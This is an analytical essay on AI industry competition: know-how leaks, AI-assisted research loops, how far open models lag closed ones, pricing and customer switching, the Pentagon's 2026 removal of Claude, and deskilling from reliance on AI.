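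A researcher who leaves a laboratory takes what she has learned with her. Suppose a leading laboratory finds 12 useful methods a year that it doesn't publish, and each takes nine months on average to reach a rival. At any time, the rival lacks about nine of the leader's methods. If people change jobs more often and the delay falls to three months, it lacks only about three. The leader's advantage in know-how therefore depends on how long its discoveries stay secret as well as how fast it makes them. Californian law makes it easier for know-how to spread, because it generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, although it does protect trade secrets.

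Public data on these movements are poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. When a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half its people have been there for less than a year. If the know-how were extremely slow to teach, such companies would have fallen behind as they grew. But the totals include salespeople and lawyers, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers, by seniority.

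AI companies don't routinely disclose how many researchers leave or where they go, so most of the evidence concerns people well known enough to make the news. Andrew Tulloch joined Meta from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. He became known as one of the best-paid employees in the industry, and his very high pay kept him at Meta for about a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that Tulloch was leaving and had waited only until Meta launched its Muse assistant.

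People who leave a laboratory sometimes found new ones, and the most important example is Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees started it in 2021 and overtook OpenAI despite its early lead. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's best model. But Anthropic also needed billions of dollars from investors, and few founders can raise as much. Thinking Machines is still releasing models without Tulloch. Its November release, Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20 on the index, but the model is deliberately small, so the score is weak evidence of the researchers' ability.

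### What if AI does the research?

All this assumes that people do the research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The rise is striking, but Anthropic was measuring itself and used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed set of tasks and finished them instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, and the whole set would be finished only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

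Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures:

- Technical workers told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers put their own gain at about fourfold.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Models from 2025 had done so 50% of the time.
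- The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs its internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

These figures all indicate increases, but none measures how much faster AI itself improves. People often misjudge their own productivity, and an eightfold increase in code may come with a much smaller increase in ideas.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

The same paper's 15% threshold for progress that keeps accelerating by itself comes from following a small improvement around the loop.

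1. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so that a model of a given ability needs less computing. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. A gain of 1% in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. Each extra point makes research more productive by some percentage, x.

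If x is about 15, then 0.065 points add about 1% to research productivity, so a 1% improvement produces another of the same size. If x is lower, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate x at 9 from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. Claude gained 16 points over the period, and a 9% rise per point, compounded 16 times, is about a fourfold gain. At that rate, a 1% improvement produces a further improvement of just under 0.6%.

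They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of METR's range, would make x only about 4. But 9 is an average over more than a year, so the latest points may have added more.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Another estimate in the paper is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and an x of 9 would be above it. The paper's conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable, but it depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

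Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it ten times cheaper again saves less than 5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress could also stall because experiments need computers that AI can't supply, or it could continue only in tasks such as coding, where a machine can check the answer.

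### Who gains from the loop?

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still widen the gap between a rich laboratory and a poor one. Suppose one laboratory always has twice the research staff and computers of another. On the assumptions above, its algorithms would end up about twice as efficient without AI's help. If each laboratory used its own AI for research and x were 9, the richer laboratory's algorithms would end up about five times as efficient. If the poorer laboratory could use the richer one's best model for research, both would get the same help, and the ratio would fall back to about two.

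Much therefore depends on who can use the best model, and how soon. Developers help followers by selling access to many of their strongest models, but they can use each model before they release it, as Sumner did when he rewrote Bun. A delay of a few weeks matters little, but a developer that kept its best research model to itself for a year would gain much more. Above the threshold, its head start would grow even against a rival with equal resources. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then become large differences in power between companies or countries.

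AI may also slow the leaks of know-how that have helped followers so far. Meta could hire people from OpenAI, but that wouldn't give it a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers. In the earlier example, if AI doubled the leader's discoveries to 24 a year and also doubled the delay before they reached a rival to 18 months, the rival would lack 36 methods instead of nine. However, AI could also make copying easier, because AI agents leave behind code and written records of what they tried. This knowledge is explicit, so anyone who obtained it could copy in an afternoon what used to take years of working together to learn.

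MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about practice would also apply to the human researchers. If the researchers mainly approve what AI proposes, and new recruits never learn to run an experiment, their skills will fade as those of idle weapons designers would. A laboratory that later lost access to its AI, or stopped trusting it, would have its old papers and code but few people who could continue the work.

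## DeepSeek and other followers: evidence against increasing returns

In Arthur's model, once an option gets far enough ahead, every later user chooses it. If increasing returns were that strong in AI, the leading developer would pull further ahead, stay in first place and charge far more than its costs for years. These predictions can be checked against the open-weight models that Chinese developers have released since late 2024, which come close to the best American ones.

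Increasing returns can exist even when a rival catches up. The leader may still gain from its extra computers, data and staff while published research and copying help its rivals even more. If copying became harder, the same advantages could start to widen the lead.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. On benchmarks, V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models.

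DeepSeek saved computing with a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

calculations. Using every parameter each time would have taken 18 times as many.

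The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main training run took nearly all of this time. The cost excludes salaries, earlier research and trial runs. If DeepSeek used 90% of its research computing for experiments, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, its full computing bill would have been closer to $56 million.

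The narrower figure is plausible, though some people doubted even that. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that a model of this design should need about 2.5 million GPU hours, within about 10% of what DeepSeek reported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips to train the largest Llama 3.1.

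V3 also followed existing cost trends more closely than the headlines suggested. *LLMs4All* cites estimates of $50–100 million for training GPT-4. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys a third more computing, the same training would have cost about $4–9 million when V3 came out 21 months later. DeepSeek did somewhat better than that, because V3 was stronger than GPT-4. But a follower can expect most of this saving if it waits for costs to fall.

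In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem step by step before it answers. The $5.6 million does not include the additional training that produced R1. DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem several times, checked the answers automatically and made the successful attempts more likely. Its method, GRPO, scores each attempt against the average for the same problem, so a correct answer counts for more on a problem that the model usually gets wrong. This avoids training a second large model to judge the first.

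DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 also arrived four months after OpenAI previewed o1, whereas open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on unusual programming problems.

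### How far behind are open models now?

Several other Chinese companies now compete with DeepSeek to make the best open-weight model. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 158.2. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

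In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag closed ones in hacking skills. It gave models 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, while on the 32-step attack the lag was just under seven months. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

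The table adds two more recent results and an older one from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of its research on the subject.

| What the researchers tested | Lag of open models | When |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | About 4 months | January–May 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | Summer 2026 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Just under 7 months | Summer 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
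| Hacking skills, combined index (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| General ability of models small enough for a home computer (Epoch AI) | Up to a year | August 2025 |

How far DeepSeek's V4-Pro lags depends on the test. On AISI's short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even in its time. Short tests may therefore overstate how well followers are keeping up, although AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

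Practical usefulness also came later than the benchmark scores. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but it describes two models from summer 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, as capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. By October, Epoch AI's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

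### How followers catch up with less computing

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks how companies with so much less computing stay close behind.

Followers could invent better methods than the leaders. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 use several original methods, and a shortage of computers gives researchers a reason to look for methods that need less computation. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay staff much more, and Google and OpenAI produced most of the major advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so its richer rivals can use them.

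Copying is a more promising way for followers to catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Rivals who know only that something works already know where to direct their computing power. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Leaders can also copy followers, and researchers move in both directions.

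Distillation, as most of the industry loosely uses the term, means training a model on another model's outputs. For example, a follower could train its model on a leading model's answers to a million difficult questions. The follower's model would learn to give similar answers without having to discover them by trial and error. DeepSeek used R1 this way to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% after this training, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

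Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, far more than R1's distillation needed. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing several-fold but doesn't close it. The evidence is thin, since the savings vary widely between benchmarks. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* similarly argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch but doesn't explain everything Chinese developers have achieved.

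Followers also gain by waiting. Suppose each developer's computing grows fourfold and its algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Effective computing then grows twelvefold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's would reach the leader's current level in about 11 months. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of only about 2.3-fold, so copying and distillation would have to supply another factor of about four. This rough calculation fits Epoch AI's guess and suggests how far open models might fall behind without those shortcuts.

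### What leaders and governments can restrict

The US export controls that push Chinese companies away from CUDA also limit what they can train. The first restrictions on AI chips date from October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3, to stay within those limits. V3 therefore shows, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes, that controls can't stop a capable company from coming close to the leaders. But that paper also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that his company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

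A chip shortage hurts followers more as the leaders build more data centres. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power between the United States and China has probably not changed much so far. It expects American data centres and export controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, and possibly to widen it, though Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. If American companies pull ahead for this reason, government power will have caused part of a lead that people might attribute to increasing returns.

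Leading AI companies can also make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or offering their best models only to selected customers. Sequoia Capital expects such enforcement to slow large-scale distillation but not end it. A company that withholds a model altogether prevents others from distilling it, but also gives up the revenue from selling it.

Followers may also stop releasing open models, as Meta did with Muse, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu, by contrast, began releasing them and cited DeepSeek as a reason. The supply of open models therefore depends on decisions that a few companies can change.

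Releasing a model's weights, by contrast, is irreversible. Once people have copies, as they do of GLM-5.3, the developer can't withdraw them or restore any safety training that somebody has removed. A leader can still protect its next model.

### When a constant lag is a growing gap

Followers can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the difference in ability grows. Suppose the length of the longest task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and followers are four months behind. When the leader can complete an 8-hour task, followers can complete a 4-hour task. A year later, the leader can complete a 64-hour task and followers a 32-hour task. The ratio is still two, but the difference has grown from 4 hours to 32.

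Whether the time lag or the capability gap matters more depends on how the AI is used. A company with a 10-hour task has to wait four months for an open model that can do it, however fast AI is improving. But if two companies use AI to compete, for example in trading or AI research, the one whose system can take on tasks twice as long keeps a large advantage.

Estimates of the lag also depend on when researchers measure it. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from each leading open model's release to the date a closed model first reached the same score. By this method, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index and GPT-5.4 had reached that score in March. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by June. Something similar may explain why Epoch AI's figures look inconsistent. Epoch puts the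 lag at four months, but it compares the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

So far, the evidence on capability counts against the idea that a leader moves steadily further ahead. Followers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power have stayed within months of them. But the followers have not overtaken the leaders, and their lag is no longer clearly shrinking. This is consistent with moderate increasing returns that leaks and copying have largely offset.

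### Seven weeks in first place

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Half of the leaders since then have held the top spot for about seven weeks or less.

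The lead also moved between companies. These figures don't show this because they count models, so a company that replaced its own best model every seven weeks would look just as unstable while always remaining first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, OpenAI regained the lead in December, Google took it back in February and OpenAI returned to the top in March. But some of these changes were tiny. GPT-5.2 was only 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while the uncertainty range for each score spans about ten points.

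The turnover is strong evidence that no single developer has locked in first place, but much weaker evidence that newcomers can take the lead, because the companies that held it in these months were already among the richest in the industry.

### Cheaper intelligence at a steady price

The best evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use hundreds of models with the same code. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined its public data with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its initial level in two years. At equal benchmark scores, open models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones.

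Competition between hosts explains part of this difference. Any company with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. The number of companies selling access to models through OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. By then, at least ten companies were offering each of 14 open models.

The best closed models have not become cheaper in the same way. Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for its predecessor, and closed models usually keep their launch price while they are on sale. Customers get better models for their money, but the average price they paid per token barely changed during 2025. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists June 2026 prices per million output tokens of $30 for GPT-5.5, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $4.10 for GLM-5.2.

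Increasing returns have therefore not protected developers' prices for any fixed level of ability. This will be hard to reverse, because a developer that raised its prices, as the internet platforms did, for an ability that open models already have would lose customers to companies hosting those models. A developer can still charge a high price for abilities that no one else offers yet.

### Do customers switch?

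Usage shares on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic reached 50% early in the year, Google had just over 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for 60% of usage, but none of them existed in February.

Customers switched less than these numbers suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly took usage from older ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where these findings were discussed, concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's customers. Market shares can still change quickly because the market is growing, and new customers and uses go to new models.

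Azure's records provide similar evidence. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to one model, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. They therefore barely pass Page's test of continuing to use two suppliers. Their reliance on one model suggests some attachment to it, though it could simply be the best model for their work.

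Neither dataset represents the whole market. OpenRouter attracts start-ups and programmers, who can switch models there with very little effort. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so its records contain little evidence about switching between developers. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and a third has a position at Amazon.

Customers also respond weakly to price. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter, finds that a model that is 10% cheaper gets only about 0.5–0.7% more use, but cheaper models are often worse. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open model. In their preferred estimate, cutting the price by 10% raises usage by about 12%, so the seller's revenue hardly changes. This is a small response for identical products, which suggests that speed, reliability or habit also matter.

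Paying more for a model may be reasonable for demanding work. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A company whose engineers cost $100 an hour would lose that $9.05 saving if the cheaper model required six more minutes of their time on each task. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that people who gain little from AI will move to open models, while those who gain a lot will stay with premium ones. In the paper's economic model, the premium developer's best response is to cut prices for customers in between.

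### Who earns the money?

Open models had about 25% of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025, down from 45% in August. If they cost a tenth as much as closed models, they brought in only about 3% of the revenue. Followers can therefore come close to the leaders in ability and win a quarter of the usage while earning very little.

Revenue doesn't guarantee profit, because each leading developer has to pay for its next model before rivals match the current one. Anthropic's first operating profit, in spring 2026, is too recent to show that high margins last. Prices have held up across several generations of closed models, which is some evidence of pricing power, but developers have kept that power only by continuing to improve their models.

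So far, rapid growth has let newcomers win business without taking anyone else's customers. If growth slows, more of the firms buying models will already have a favourite, and the leaders' existing customers will be a larger advantage than in 2025.

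## Claude in the Pentagon: removing AI from connected systems

A programmer on OpenRouter can switch models with little effort, but a large organisation may have connected a model to its databases, trained staff to work with it and had its security officials approve it. To change the model, it would have to redo that work. This interdependence is institutional complementarity, the source of increasing returns that Douglass North added to Arthur's four.

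The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized the idea in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990). Two activities are complements if doing more of one raises the gain from doing more of the other. For example, machines that switch quickly between products are most useful in a factory that also makes small batches, holds little stock and updates its products often. A factory that bought the machines but kept its long production runs would gain little from them.

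Peter Hall and David Soskice applied the idea to whole economies in *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). German companies traditionally relied on patient lenders and owners, which helped them keep workers through a bad year and so gave workers a reason to learn skills specific to one industry. American companies are under more pressure from the stock market and dismiss people more easily, so their workers do better with general skills. A country that copied only the German training system might therefore not get the same results.

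Suppose an organisation depends on a data platform and an AI model, each controlled by a different department. The system is worth 10 a year with both old parts, 6 if only one is changed, because the parts no longer fit, and 12 if both are changed. The first department to change its part causes a loss of 4, so neither wants to go first, although changing both together would gain 2.

A boss who controls both departments can order them to move. But the system loses 4 a year while it is half-changed and gains only 2 a year afterwards, so recovering the loss from a six-month transition takes another year. The loss would shrink if AI agents could rewrite the connections between the parts, as they rewrote Bun, and if a half-changed system were worth 10 or more, either department could safely go first. Once both parts are new, a similar loss discourages going back, because undoing one change lowers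 the system's value from 12 to 6.

### What the government ordered

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke a law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

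Anthropic refused, and several orders followed.

| Date in 2026 | Order | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | None for most agencies; six months for those such as the Pentagon |
| 27 February | Hegseth barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic | None, though Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months |
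| 3 March | Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | None |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks | 180 days |

The last of these orders also gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, though Claude may not have been running in all of them. Only the chief information officer could grant an exemption, and only for critical missions with "no viable alternative".

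### Two laws and two rulings

The government had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company challenged the label in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, a senior Pentagon official told the company they were "very close" to a contract. Her ruling stops the government from enforcing the wider bans but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

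The appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, because it did not want judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* explains the majority's view that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm if its actions could limit something the military needs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon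 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the government can't enforce Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. That ban would have put much more pressure on companies to leave Anthropic, because a contractor that used Claude only for its commercial customers would have had to give up either Claude or its military business.

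Both courts also considered how much control Anthropic keeps over Claude after delivery. In the California case, nobody disputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model running on military systems. An improved version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon tests it first. The appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On either account, Anthropic could not turn off the copy the Pentagon already had, and the Pentagon depended on Anthropic mainly for new versions and permission to use them.

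### Hours for a chatbot, seven months for Maven

Some agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI service. Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury's systems within a week. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only after the order, which suggests it had no complete list of what relied on Claude.

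The Pentagon took much longer. On 5 October, 220 days after the first order and over a month past both deadlines, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

The main difficulty seems to have been Maven, the Pentagon's primary platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to find and sort satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped with tasks such as identifying possible targets, and officials used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, had made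 a similar point in March, saying "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk, Citing Policy Conflicts*.

Replacements also needed approval for secret work. Anthropic's vetting for Top Secret clearance had taken 18 months, and in March 2026 it was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, as CBS News reported. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on those systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

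Complementarity predicts the contrast between a blocked website and Maven, but the 220 days are a poor measure of how long the technical work took. For most of that time, the California injunction stopped the Pentagon from enforcing one of its two designations, though it never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The United States also went to war with Iran the day after the first order, and commanders had good reason not to change their intelligence tools during the war.

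Some people also wanted to keep Claude. A former senior official told the BBC there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Pentagon staff kept using Anthropic's models throughout the dispute, including its powerful new Mythos models. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April, weeks after NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services. NASA returned more because the new model was good than because an old one was hard to remove.

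The Pentagon's use of Claude ended quickly. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use for operations against Iran about a week before the Pentagon's announcement. If both accounts are right, the replacements were probably ready by then, and the appeals court's ruling ten days earlier may have determined the date.

The public record of what replaced Claude is thin. The Pentagon has signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and OpenAI's tools have spread in some military departments, according to the BBC's sources. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations, as reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026). But Palantir had good reason to reassure its customer. None of these accounts specifies which model took over which task, what the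 change cost, or whether analysts now make more mistakes. Accounts also conflict on whether the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says it did after the March designation, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

Complementarity therefore seems to have delayed Claude's removal by months at most, even in wartime, though the Pentagon could give orders to everyone involved and pay several suppliers at once. It could now make Claude's return harder. Trump was praising Anthropic's chief executive by early October, but if analysts have rebuilt their work around OpenAI's models, they would have to change it again to bring Claude back.

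### Contractors, and a supplier that leaves

Contractors varied as much as agencies. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026). One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. But trade associations told the California court that workflows had been "thrown into disarray" and that members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations supported Anthropic's case, so they had reason to stress the damage, and Lockheed had reason to play it down.

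A contractor also has to decide what counts as removing Claude. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* warned that companies might have to disclose or undo Claude's part in proposals, software and other work for the Pentagon. Finding all the code Claude helped write could take far longer than blocking the model, which takes minutes, and any code that was missed would still work.

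In the case of Cursor, an AI code editor, the supplier decided to withdraw its models. OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access in November 2026. Cursor already lets programmers choose among models from several developers, so it can lose one developer's models and still work. A replacement model also has fewer requirements to meet in Cursor than in Maven, because it doesn't need a security clearance to read and edit code.

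Cursor could still lose a lot of business. The editor and the model are complements too, so a programmer who prefers OpenAI's models to Cursor can keep the models and change editors. The numbers of users who switched models and who left would therefore be better evidence of dependence than how quickly Cursor connected a substitute. Cursor is also more exposed than the Pentagon in one way, because its users send requests to OpenAI's models over the internet and OpenAI can cut them off, whereas Anthropic couldn't turn off a model already running on military systems.

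### From one supplier to AI as such

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models. Hegseth had promised a "seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". The removal therefore shows that the Pentagon could replace one supplier, but leaves open whether it could work without AI.

Giving up AI would mean changing people's jobs back. In software engineering, Schieferdecker describes work moving from writing code to stating what a system should do, designing its structure and checking the results. Engineers used to keep requirements, plans and tests that a person had approved, whereas AI agents produce many temporary plans and drafts that they later overwrite. A team that wanted to work by hand again might find fewer documents written for people. Schieferdecker is arguing about where the profession is going and does not measure how many teams already work this way.

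Better evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after. They may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the researchers did not assign examinations at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

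An organisation can lose skills without dismissing anyone. If 10% of a department's analysts leave each year and it replaces them with people who have only worked with AI, after five years 41% of its staff will never have done the job without it. If the department doesn't replace the leavers, because AI has taken over their work, it will instead be 41% smaller. Going back to working without AI would take as long as hiring and training new analysts, and they would need experienced people to learn from, as weapons designers do.

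An obvious remedy is for a department to do some of its work without AI every month, as pilots practise flying by hand. This practice takes time, however, and a manager who cancels it saves money now and leaves the consequences to a successor.

### When everyone stops checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to explain how sensible individual choices could produce this kind of dependence. A user decides how much work to hand to AI and how carefully to check it, then adjusts as she sees the results. If most answers are good enough for her, she settles into a routine. Hila then considers many people doing this, first without communicating, then while watching what others around them do, and finally under shared rules. Without communication or rules, users face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for herself and all end up worse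 off.

Suppose ten analysts write reports with AI and all rely on one another's. Checking a report takes time that its author values at 3, and the improvement is worth 1 to each of the ten. If everyone checks, each analyst gains 10, or 7 after subtracting the time spent. But an analyst who stops checking still gains 9 from her colleagues' checking and spends no time on her own. Everyone therefore has a reason to stop, and if they all stop, they all gain nothing.

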